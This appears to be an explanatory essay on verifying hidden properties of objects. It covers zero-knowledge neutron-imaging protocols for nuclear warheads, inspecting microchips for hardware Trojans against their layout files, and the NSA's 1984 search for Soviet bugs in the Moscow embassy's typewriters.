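*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method in which the inspection equipment never records the warhead's secret design. The method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique from the 1980s for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

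They had earlier illustrated the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags containing the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them, which makes him fairly confident that the tenth pair also matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags very probably match. Bob still doesn't know how many marbles were in either bag, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

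In the warhead version, bubbles replace the marbles. A bubble detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so those from several exposures add up. The detector needs no electronics, so there is no circuit in which to hide a switch.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the steps:

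1. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is the bubble count a detector would reach with nothing between it and the neutron source.
2. The inspector announces the orientations and detector positions to be measured.
3. For each position, the host works out the count N_exp that a real warhead would produce. In private, it then exposes two detectors to neutrons until each holds about N_max − N_exp bubbles, and covers them so that nobody can see inside.
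4. The inspector chooses which detector of each pair to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the item under test.
5. The host places each item in the beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles afterwards.

Suppose N_max is 1,000. At one position the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles, so the host preloads 400. Behind a denser part only 150 new bubbles will form, so the host preloads 850. Every detector finishes at about 1,000, as if there had been no warhead, so the inspector sees a flat image they could have predicted.

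The random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the host always preloaded exactly 400 bubbles, the total would average 1,000 but have a variance of only 600, and an inspector who saw enough repetitions could work out the secret number from that variance. The preload therefore has to follow a Poisson distribution too, with a mean of 400. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total has a mean and variance of 1,000 whatever the warhead's design.

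### The odds for a host that cheats

Now suppose the item under test is a fake. If the host prepares both sets of detectors to suit a real warhead, the fake will leave a visible pattern. If it prepares both to suit the fake, the reference warhead will leave one. Its best option is to prepare one set for each and hope that the inspector assigns them correctly, which happens half the time. With fresh detectors and a fresh choice in every round, the chance of getting through n rounds is

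(1/2)ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ.

After five rounds, a fake has a 1/32 chance of passing, or about 3%, so the inspector catches it about 97% of the time. After ten rounds, its chance of passing is 1 in 1,024. The chance that an item is fake given that it has passed is a different number, because it also depends on how likely the inspector thought a fake was before the test.

Testing many items together needs fewer rounds. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 items and one reference, with 26 sets of detectors that the inspector assigns at random. If one item is fake, the host escapes detection only if the set rigged for that item is assigned to it. The chance of this is 1 in 26, so the inspector catches the host 96% of the time. With two fakes, the chance of escape falls to 1 in 325. If all 25 items are fake, it rises back to 1 in 26, because the host then escapes if the one set that isn't rigged is assigned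 to the reference.

Real measurements are less decisive than this because the counts vary randomly. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated that if this variation lets a mismatched item pass 10% of the time, a host presenting ten items, including the reference, has up to a 19% chance of escaping detection in a single round. More rounds reduce that chance.

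A host caught cheating also reveals some of its secrets, because the pattern left in the detectors contains information about the warhead. Glaser told Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, that this should itself deter cheating, since a host might get away with it once but would eventually be caught.

### How small a difference the tests found

Most of the published tests are computer simulations. Several use the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. Slides from a talk by Glaser and Goldston (2015), *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, include a harder case, in which only 7% of the tungsten is missing, and another in which only the isotopes change.

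| Object | Kind of test | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a plutonium core | Simulation | 800 grams of plutonium removed | Visible when the two images are subtracted |
| British Test Object | Simulation | All the tungsten replaced with lead | Missed less than 1% of the time with 60 to 65 detectors |
| British Test Object | Simulation | 543 grams of tungsten removed from one place | Visible in the image |
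| Steel and aluminium cubes | Experiment | One steel cube added or removed | Detected with near certainty |
| Steel and aluminium cubes | Experiment | One steel cube replaced with aluminium | Borderline (p = 0.013) |

In their 2016 experiment, Philippe and colleagues arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors behind them. They tested each arrangement in ten exposures of about four minutes, which produced a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result. Swapping the pattern left to right was easy to detect, as was adding or removing a steel cube.

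Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was much harder to detect. A genuine item would deviate at least as much as this fake did 1.3% of the time. An inspector who rejects any item whose deviation has a probability below 5% would catch the fake, but would also reject one genuine item in 20 and have to test it again, while a 1% threshold would let the fake through. Longer exposures would reduce counting noise, but slowly, from about 3% at 1,200 bubbles to 1% at 10,000.

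*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer imager that needs no beam because it detects neutrons the object itself emits. In the demonstration, it gave correct results for both matching and non-matching items.

### Equality without a description

An inspector can confirm that a copy of a warhead matches the original without knowing the size, position or material of any part, provided that the original is available for comparison. Someone building the copy needs to know all of these for every part.

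A close parallel comes from communication complexity, the study of how much information people have to exchange to compute something together. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether the strings are the same. If they have to be right every time and can't use randomness, one of them may as well send the whole string. With any message shorter than n bits, there are fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings must produce the same message. Even if Alice and Bob send messages back and forth, they still need about n bits in total.

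With randomness, about log n bits are enough. Alice treats her string as a large number, picks a random prime below n², and sends Bob the prime and the remainder when she divides her number by it. Bob divides his own number by the same prime. If the strings match, so do the remainders. If they differ, the remainders agree only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference is less than 2ⁿ, so it has fewer than n prime factors, while there are at least n²/(2 ln n) primes to choose from. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most

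2 ln n / n.

For strings of 10¹² bits, one for each cubic micrometre of a one-centimetre cube, Alice sends about 160 bits, and the chance of a mistake is less than 1 in 18 billion.

This reduces how much Alice and Bob have to communicate, but not how much they have to read. Each has to go through their entire string to calculate a remainder, since any bit they skipped could be the one that differs. Similarly, the beam has to pass through the whole warhead, because a part that no neutron crosses doesn't affect the count.

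The most useful feature of the mathematical test is that it detects a tiny difference as easily as a large one, because changing a single bit changes the remainder for almost every prime. The physical test also lacks this feature, since a small change to a warhead changes the bubble count only slightly. Randomness in the warhead protocol stops the host from fitting a set of detectors to a fake, but it doesn't magnify a small difference.

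A hollow one millimetre across inside a block of steel would raise the count in a detector that views one square centimetre by about 0.02%, based on Philippe and colleagues' report that 2.54 centimetres of steel blocks 44% of the neutrons. The detector would have to collect about 19 million bubbles for that change just to equal the random noise. Each detector in the experiment held about 21,000 droplets and gained roughly 120 bubbles per exposure. At that rate, the measurement would take over a year of continuous beam.

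This is probably acceptable for a treaty, because a host that wants to keep a useful amount of plutonium has to hold back hundreds of grams or more. The same method would be poor at finding a small device added to an otherwise genuine object.

### Differences the beam does not register

Some differences are large but have little effect on the chosen radiation. A neutron shadow depends on the total material along each line, so steel in front of aluminium looks much the same as aluminium in front of steel. The inspector can deal with this by asking the host to turn the object.

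Telling isotopes apart is a more serious difficulty. A bomb needs uranium rich in uranium-235, but the fast 14-MeV neutrons used in most of these tests split uranium-235 and uranium-238 at similar rates. Glaser and colleagues noted that the chain of further fissions would still differ between the two, and suggested adding measurements with slower neutrons.

Other researchers use neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb strongly. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment in which the object stands behind a filter whose composition the inspector doesn't know, so the inspector can infer only the combined contents of the object and filter. For *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a proof-of-concept circuit that shows only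 the counts within a few chosen energy ranges. The circuit brings back the information barrier, but it is made of separate analog components, which should be easier to examine than a computer.

All of these methods depend on an assumption that no comparison can confirm. Philippe and colleagues explicitly assume that for every fake that differs significantly, some combination of angle and neutron energy would probably expose it. The treaty partners have to decide what counts as significant, and physicists have to try to think of fakes that break the assumption.

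### What the Sandia panel found

In September 2014, specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for weaknesses in the protocol. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which they thought could also be valuable with other kinds of detector. They were less sure that the method would keep the host's secrets.

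If a warhead stands slightly out of position, its edges appear in the image. If the beam is too weak, every detector reads too low by an amount that depends on the design. If the beam fails to switch on, the detectors show the entire preload. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. The panel also thought that an inspector would want to see the equipment reject a fake before trusting it, but any rejection reveals part of the preload.

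The number of rounds is also limited. A cryptographer can repeat a test thousands of times with almost no effort, but the panel expected each warhead measurement to take between tens of minutes and hours, and could not imagine many more than tens of measurements per object. That is enough for the five rounds worked out above, though perhaps not for all the angles and energies an inspector might want.

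Glaser and colleagues had already suggested in 2013 that the host shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector would see an odd count without knowing where it came from. The panel proposed much the same thing. Glaser and Goldston offered another safeguard in their 2015 talk, in which someone photographs the detectors without developing the film and the host then examines the detectors in private. If the counts reveal nothing secret, the host releases them, and the inspector compares them with the photographs to check that nobody has altered them. This protects an honest host from an accident. But a dishonest host could refuse to release an incriminating result and blame a misaligned container, so the two sides would need a rule for how often that excuse is acceptable.

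### Where the first reference comes from

The panel's most basic objection was that the protocol shows only that the items are the same. The items the host declares could all be matching empty containers. If the reference is also a fake, the host can make every set of detectors to match it and will pass every round.

The proposers suggest taking the reference warhead from a missile on active duty. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes a version in which the inspector selects several such warheads. At least some deployed warheads must be real, so if all the items are identical, they are all real. Goldston's *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties* (2024) presents a similar plan, in which the inspector picks M warheads from the deployed force, the host picks N from storage,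 and all of them have to match.

The Sandia panel pointed out that a host could install a fake on a missile in advance, and agreed that choosing several missiles at random would help. If the host has put identical decoys on half of its missiles, the chance that five random picks are all decoys is again 1 in 32, and any mixture of real warheads and decoys will fail the comparison. If 90% of the missiles carry decoys, the chance rises to 59%, but the host has given up most of its working arsenal. So the inspector's confidence in the reference comes from a judgement about what a nuclear power would be willing to do, not from any measurement of the warhead.

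Somebody also has to guard the reference from then on. The proposed protocol requires it to be present at each later inspection, with seals and records to show that nobody has swapped it. Each reference covers only one design. Princeton University (2016) still listed the details of obtaining and confirming a target warhead among the important unresolved questions.

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tried to verify warheads without a reference. In their simulations, a neural network classifies neutron patterns scrambled by a plastic wall with randomly filled holes. It learned to detect whether an item contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. It also accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's, which the team counted as a success because it suggested that the network was not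 relying on the warhead's design. But this is again an attribute check, so under a treaty that counts warheads, a host could hand over loose uranium from a warehouse and keep the warhead.

Neither kind of check covers warheads that the host never declares. Glaser and Goldston called this problem very important but did not cover it in their talk, because finding a hidden warhead requires searching the host's territory.

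## A microchip compared with its design file

Unlike a warhead inspector, who has no drawing of a real warhead, the buyer of a custom microchip usually has its design, because a chip begins as a computer file. The designers send the factory a layout that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire, layer by layer, and the factory makes the chip from it. Few physical objects have such a complete specification.

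The layout also divides the checking into small, repetitive pieces. Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each do one simple thing, such as output a 1 only when both inputs are 1. The same types of cell repeat in straight rows, with idle filler cells in the gaps. A checker can go down the list of cells and see whether the right block is in each place, without understanding what the whole circuit does. A list of a million cells is far shorter than a list of volume elements. The transistors of an ordinary chip all lie in one layer, so the checker searches an area for wrong cells instead of a volume.

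### Why buyers still worry

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send the layout to a specialised manufacturer, often in another country, and the finished chips then pass through packagers, distributors and couriers. Anyone in this chain could alter or swap the chips. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, such as a kill switch or a circuit that leaks encryption keys. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the security researcher Steffen Becker describes an extreme case in which an attacker could paralyse parts of a telephone network at the push of a button.

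Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a Trojan, because its maker can design it to stay dormant. Suppose it activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester who feeds the chip a billion random numbers a second would need nearly 600 years, on average, to find it. Until then the chip works correctly, which makes the Trojan a hidden property in the sense used earlier.

A chip's label is weak evidence of what is inside. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), the hardware engineer Andrew Huang describes tracing a batch of faulty products to their memory cards. The cards were all labelled with the same brand and capacity, but when he dissolved the plastic in acid, he found many different chips inside. He suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs.

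### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

A buyer who has the layout file can compare it with the chip. Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well this works in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They had both the chips and the original files because one of them, Thorben Moos, had designed four chips for his doctoral research and had them manufactured. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of technology, which are named for the approximate size of their smallest features.

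The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" changed the design files instead. This works because the comparison only looks for differences between chip and file, and changing either one can produce the same difference. The team made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four made the chip appear to contain an extra logic cell where the file showed filler, and six made it appear to contain the wrong type of cell. In total, the team changed 40 of 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000.

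A "blue team" then had to find the changes without knowing where they were. The team milled and etched away silicon from the back of each chip to expose the undersides of the cells, then photographed these with a scanning electron microscope. The picture of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 images.

The pictures did not line up directly with the files because an image taken from the back is a mirror image of the layout, and errors in joining the pictures had stretched the result into a slight trapezoid. The blue team fixed this with a perspective correction, which can also straighten a photograph of a building taken at an angle. Unlike the software that corrects for shrinkage in soft tissue, this correction is much too rigid to hide a single misplaced cell.

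The software then cut out every cell. If the file showed a cell as filler, the software looked for the bright dots of metal contacts, which are found in logic cells but not in filler. It compared every other cell with a reference cell of the same type from the same chip. The results come from the slides of Puschner and colleagues.

| Chip | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Computing |
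|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were also 517 false alarms, which one person could check in under nine hours at a minute each. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells, so the researchers expect a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips to improve the results.

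This result is impressive, but 40 changes is a small sample. The team found all 30 changes on the three older chips, yet by the 3/n rule the true miss rate for such changes could still be about 10%. On the 28 nm chip, the team missed half of the replacements. These misses may matter less if a useful Trojan needs many changes. If each replaced cell has an even chance of escaping notice, ten replaced cells would all escape only once in 1,024 tries.

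This calculation assumes that misses are independent, and the red team placed its changes at random, whereas an adversarial producer would choose the changes that are hardest to see. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that some look-alike cells pass this kind of inspection, though designers can leave such cells out of a chip with almost no overhead. They also improved the image analysis and found all 40 of the original changes, but with many more false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

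Larger chips take longer to image. The 28 nm chip needed about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, a chip of 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for five months. Several microscopes could share the work only if the team cut the chip into pieces or used several copies of it.

### The chips nobody dissects

The blue team learned a great deal about the four chips it inspected, but the inspection destroyed them. A buyer who inspects chips this way wants to use the others from the same batch, and has to infer from the destroyed chips that those can be trusted.

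The inference from one sample to the rest is stronger for chips than for most products. A factory prints each layer by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and every chip printed from the same masks has the same layout. If someone alters a mask to add a circuit, every chip printed from it has that circuit. Dissecting one chip could therefore show whether thousands match the design file, provided they all came from the same masks.

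A dishonest factory could break that assumption. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), which looks for Trojans in magnetic images of working circuits, points out that a factory could make a second mask and use it for only part of a batch. Masks are expensive, but the cost may be worth it if the target is a bank or an army. The buyer would then have to go back to sampling. If 1% of the batch is altered, the buyer must dissect 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At 40 hours each, the rate for the 28 nm chip, this would take 16 months of continuous use of one microscope. If the factory altered only a handful of chips for one customer, dissecting a sample would almost certainly miss them.

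The buyer should at least choose the chips to dissect, at random and after delivery, because a factory that picks the samples can send only good ones.

Even if the factory is honest, the chip in a product may not match its design file, because someone can replace it later. According to *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on Huang's blog, Bunnie Studios, this can be as easy as buying a product, tampering with it and returning it to the shop in its box for the next customer.

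### No hash for hardware

Software users face a similar problem and have a good solution to it. Almost nobody who runs Linux has read its 25 million lines of code. Users rely on experts who have. By computing the hash of their own copy, users can confirm that it is the one the experts approved.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of symbols. Changing even one character produces a completely different string. The experts publish the hash of the version they reviewed, and the user computes the hash of the downloaded copy. If the strings match, the files are the same, with a negligible chance of error. Alice and Bob compared remainders for a similar purpose. A computer can also compute the hash just before running the program, which leaves an attacker hardly any time to change the file between the check and the use.

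Huang argues that hardware has no equivalent of a software hash, because no quick measurement can show a buyer that their chip is the same as the one an expert took apart. He compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since thoroughly checking how a chip is built disturbs the chip. Buyers also can't fully trust a software hash if they can't verify the chip that computes it, because a malicious chip could report the right hash for the wrong program.

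A faster microscope would not fully solve this, because two good chips always differ in many small ways, such as the exact width of each wire. A hash reacts to every change, so someone checking a file can reject any copy whose hash differs from the original's. The measurements of two good chips would never produce the same hash. An equivalent check for chips would have to ignore harmless variation and still react to any harmful change, however small, so its designer would need to know in advance which differences matter.

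Huang's first response was to build something simpler, a handheld device for private messages and passwords called Betrusted. The user can inspect the keyboard by holding it up to a light, and can see every transistor in the black-and-white display with a USB microscope. The processor is harder to check, so Huang chose an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after buying it. The user can have the design software place the circuits at random, so an attacker at the factory doesn't know which part of the silicon will handle the secrets. To be sure of capturing the secrets, the attacker would have to alter so much of the chip that an ordinary X-ray would show the difference in size. The random placement works like the warhead inspector's last-minute choice, but using an FPGA makes the device slower and more expensive than one with a purpose-built chip.

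### X-raying the chip that will be used

The other way to close the gap is to examine the actual chip without destroying it. Electron microscopes can't do this because electrons barely penetrate the surface. X-rays pass through the chip, but no available X-ray lens can focus them finely enough to show a modern transistor.

Ptychography produces images without a lens. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how researchers in Switzerland moved a sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps and recorded the pattern of scattered X-rays at each stop. The steps are smaller than the beam is wide, so neighbouring patterns overlap and a computer can work out what structure would produce them all. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

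The team reached a resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017 but then struggled to improve it. They eventually discovered that the beam was wobbling, which blurred every long exposure. They solved this by taking many short exposures at each point, working out where the beam had been in each, and adding together the ones that matched. This gave a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors in a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation.

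Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours for a sample less than 5 micrometres across. The X-rays did no serious damage, but the team had already ruined the chip by cutting the sample out with an ion beam.

The instrument measured about 14,000 resolution elements per second. Suppose it could scan an intact chip at that rate, and the buyer wants to check one square millimetre to a depth of 5 micrometres. The number of elements is

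(10⁶ nm × 10⁶ nm × 5,000 nm) / (4 nm)³ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹³,

and at 14,000 a second the scan would take about 177 years.

The X-ray source has been upgraded since the experiment, and Physics Today reported that the brighter beam could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. At that speed, the square millimetre would take 4.4 years. Finishing it in a day would require an instrument another 1,600 times faster.

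Some of the needed speedup might come from taking fewer measurements. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the method is too slow for large-scale chip inspection. Because chips are built in flat layers, they aren't equally complicated in every direction. The researchers propose tuning the measurements to this structure, which should save time and reduce the radiation dose. However, a scan that omits measurements based on what a chip ought to look like may be less sensitive to a chip that looks different. Anyone using such a scan to look for Trojans would need to test it on altered chips.

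Accepting a coarser image would shorten the scan more. The Swiss researchers have also built an instrument that images flat samples without cutting out a piece, and used it on a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. At that resolution, the square millimetre contains about 105 times fewer elements, so scanning it would take 20 months at the original rate, or about two weeks with a forty-fold speed-up. This might be practical for a small and very important chip, but the image would not show the finest features.

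All of this requires a synchrotron, and Huang notes that sending a chip to Switzerland and back gives couriers two more chances to tamper with it. Laboratory machines are improving too. The instrument in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, down from 240 hours with its previous detector. Image analysis suggested that two hours would have been enough, but even at that rate, imaging a square millimetre to a depth of 5 micrometres would take most of a year.

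Making the chip is much faster than scanning it. A wafer of advanced chips, with an area of roughly 70,000 square millimetres, typically spends about three months in the factory, which works on thousands of wafers at once. At the measured rate, scanning everything on one wafer at 4 nanometres would take 12 million years. The factory is faster because the mask holds the whole pattern, so one flash of light copies billions of features, while the X-ray instrument scans a few at a time.

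If production includes learning how to make chips, checking one is far easier than producing it. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and draws on decades of know-how, while the blue team needed a mill, some chemicals, an electron microscope and image-processing software. But once the factory and masks exist, making another chip is far easier than checking every chip.

### Infrared light and self-test

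Huang has since worked on a method that does not show transistors, so that it can be cheap enough to use at home. Silicon reflects visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary digital camera sensors can detect a little of this infrared light once someone removes the filter that blocks it. Huang shines infrared light through the back of a chip already soldered to a circuit board and photographs the reflection from the metal nearest the transistors. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than with visible light, so an exposure takes several seconds.

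In *IRIS*, a talk he gave as bunnie, Huang put the cost of the parts at under 300 euros for a manually adjusted version and about 5,000 euros for an automatic one. According to Bunnie Studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the automatic version takes seconds per square millimetre and can cover a whole chip in minutes.

Infrared light can't resolve much below a micrometre, and a logic cell on a 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall. On a 130 nm chip, Huang can see individual cells as fuzzy blobs and has a reasonable chance of counting them all. On a 22 nm chip, he can only set an upper limit on their number, to within a couple of dozen extra flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). Bunnie Studios' *Name that Ware April 2026* (2026) shows clearer infrared images from a much more expensive laser microscope, though a homemade setup can show many of the same details.

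Huang relies on the chip's self-test to cover the smaller scales. Most chips contain a scan chain, extra wiring that links the storage elements into a line. A tester loads a pattern of bits through this line, lets the logic run for a step, and reads out the result. With enough patterns, the tester can confirm what the logic between the storage elements does, which an infrared picture can't show. Factories use scan chains to find manufacturing defects.

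A scan chain alone does not protect against a Trojan, because the circuit being tested produces the test results. An altered chip can detect that a test is running and return the outputs of an unaltered chip. To do this it needs extra circuitry, such as a copy of the original logic, which the infrared camera will show if it takes up enough space.

The designer can make the test harder to fake, for example by mixing data left over from normal operation into its answer. A cheating chip then has to keep track of that data too, and the more data the test mixes in, the more circuitry the cheat requires. Huang roughly estimates that on a 28 nm chip, a few bits would be enough to enlarge the cheat to several square micrometres, which should visibly change the reflection. The most advanced chips would need tests that force a cheat to use hundreds of extra gates.

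This changes the problem in a useful way, because the designer makes the smallest workable addition larger, until a cheap instrument is good enough to see it. It only works if the designer plans for inspection from the start, and the plan comes with some conditions:

- The back of the chip has to be bare silicon, preferably polished. Chips in plastic packages are out, and so are the newest processors that carry their power supply on the back.
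- The manufacturer has to share the test patterns, which are usually secret, and leave the scan chain working. Many manufacturers disable it after the factory test, since attackers could use it to read out the chip's contents.
- Someone has to supply a trustworthy reference image or layout.

Huang would like a mathematical upper bound on how much circuitry could hide from a given test, but he doesn't have one yet, and he describes the confidence the combination gives as probabilistic. He also thinks an extremely capable attacker might be able to keep the overall pattern of cells unchanged. He argues for using the combination anyway, partly because it could deter attackers. Hardly anyone looks inside the chips they buy, so an attacker who invests millions in a Trojan runs almost no risk of getting caught. If even a modest number of people checked, the attacker would have to worry about detection.

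### Screening by power consumption

The cheapest checks can be done without looking at the chip. One is to measure the current it draws, which varies slightly with what the chip is doing, so an altered chip may have an unusual pattern of power use. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tried this on a common microcontroller, a small processor like those that monitor the battery and motors in a drone.

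Researchers recorded a microchip's power use 2,000 times while it encrypted data, and trained a neural network on most of these recordings to recognise normal behaviour. They then loaded software with four malicious features, as a stand-in for altered hardware, and made another 2,000 recordings. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal recordings, the network flagged 93.2% of those made with the malicious software. Each set of recordings took only minutes to make.

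Detection rates varied widely around this average when the researchers tested the four features separately. The network detected nearly every recording of two features and about half the recordings of a third, which flipped one bit of the output. It detected none of the fourth, a secret command that made the chip reveal a stored value. The test never used that command, so the malicious code never ran. A dormant Trojan poses the same difficulty here as in ordinary testing, unless its idle circuitry draws enough power for the instrument to detect.

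Thummala and colleagues call the fourth result chance-level performance, but they report a score of 0 on a scale where guessing would give 0.5. Taken literally, a score of 0 means that the network scored every recording with the secret command as more normal than the normal recordings. The network may therefore have been responding partly to something other than tampering, such as a drift in the equipment. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so it is unclear how the method would handle the natural variation between chips.

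If it does hold up, power screening could help a buyer decide which chips to examine more closely. But a 1% false alarm rate is high for this purpose. In a shipment of 100,000 good chips, it would flag 1,000. Dissecting them all at 40 hours each would take one microscope more than four years, so the buyer would probably throw them away instead.

### How much absence a check can establish

An extra circuit on a chip needs transistors, which have a minimum size and must sit in the transistor layer, so the number of places to search is finite and fairly small. The blue team could account for every cell position on a chip, and it found all 16 added cells, including those on the 28 nm chip. If this check finds no additions on a dissected chip, a buyer can reasonably conclude that the factory added no logic cells to it, with some allowance for dust and for the small number of trials.

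For a chip that has to keep working, the available methods support a weaker conclusion, an upper limit on how much has been added, which can still be useful. Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* gives the example of a computer that overwrites all its memory when it starts, to remove any malicious code. This fails if the chip has a few kilobytes of hidden memory that the overwrite misses. An infrared image of a 22 nm chip is too coarse to show single bits, but it can show roughly how many bits each block of memory holds, which puts a limit on how much could be hidden there.

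Changes that add no components are harder to rule out. Someone could reroute the wires above the transistors, and neither the blue team's images nor Huang's would show it. Someone could also alter a transistor's behaviour by changing its doping, the small amounts of other elements that make silicon conduct. Huang notes that most inspection methods, including electron microscopy and X-ray ptychography, would not detect this, and hopes that better self-tests would force such an attack to leave a larger trace. A circuit's behaviour can also depend on physical effects that its layout doesn't record.

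Every comparison with a design file also assumes that the file can be trusted. Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume that the original layout contains no backdoors. If a dishonest employee or a compromised design tool has inserted one, the factory will reproduce it, and every cell of the chip will still match the file.

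## Listening devices in the typewriters and walls of the US embassy in Moscow

In the 1980s, American officials had to search office equipment from the Moscow embassy, and later an entire building, for listening devices of unknown size, design and location. A buyer who compares a chip with its design file, by contrast, knows roughly what an addition would look like. The equipment search succeeded. Searchers also found devices throughout the building but could never rule out that more remained, and the US government eventually replaced the upper floors.

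### Eleven tons of office equipment

In 1983 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, learned that a friendly country had found a Soviet device in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that there were probably others. They thought that searchers who took equipment apart and looked inside would normally find nothing unless they were exceptionally well trained. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the agency's own history of the episode, describes the response, Project GUNMAN.

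In February 1984, President Reagan approved a plan for the NSA to replace the embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old items in the United States. Staff had 100 days to make the swap, which the ambassador announced as a communications upgrade. They took about 10 tons of equipment in and 11 tons out, mostly by hand, because the Soviets had cut the power to the elevator.

About 25 people then searched the old equipment at NSA headquarters in Maryland. They inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it, and compared the X-rays with known standards for that item. Many of them expected to find a device in the cipher machines, but they found none there. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician who had moved on to the typewriters noticed an extra coil on a power switch. He X-rayed the whole typewriter and saw circuits he couldn't account for. His colleagues argued the next morning about whether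 he had found a bug, since some typewriters had a memory that could explain extra circuits. The position of the circuits persuaded them that he had.

Six of the 44 typewriters from Moscow contained devices. The NSA had managed to buy only 50 of the about 250 replacements the embassy needed, so most of the old typewriters were still there. Now that the searchers knew what to look for, they trained inspectors to check typewriters on site. The inspectors found seven more devices in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16. The first bugged typewriter had left for Moscow in October 1976, so the devices had gone undetected for about eight years.

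NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one of the listening devices in half an hour. If all 25 searchers worked six days a week from the start of May, finding the first one took about 1,800 working days. This comparison leaves out the effort of developing the device, which must have been large.

### Why this search worked when earlier ones had not

American inspectors had already X-rayed typewriters at the embassy in 1978. The technician who took the X-rays assumed any modification would involve the power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and a capacitor. Most of the devices then in place ran on their own batteries, and he missed them. Inspectors also found an antenna in a chimney that year, but couldn't work out what it was for. John Bainbridge, a security engineer on the 1978 trip, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that nobody understood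 the attack until 1984.

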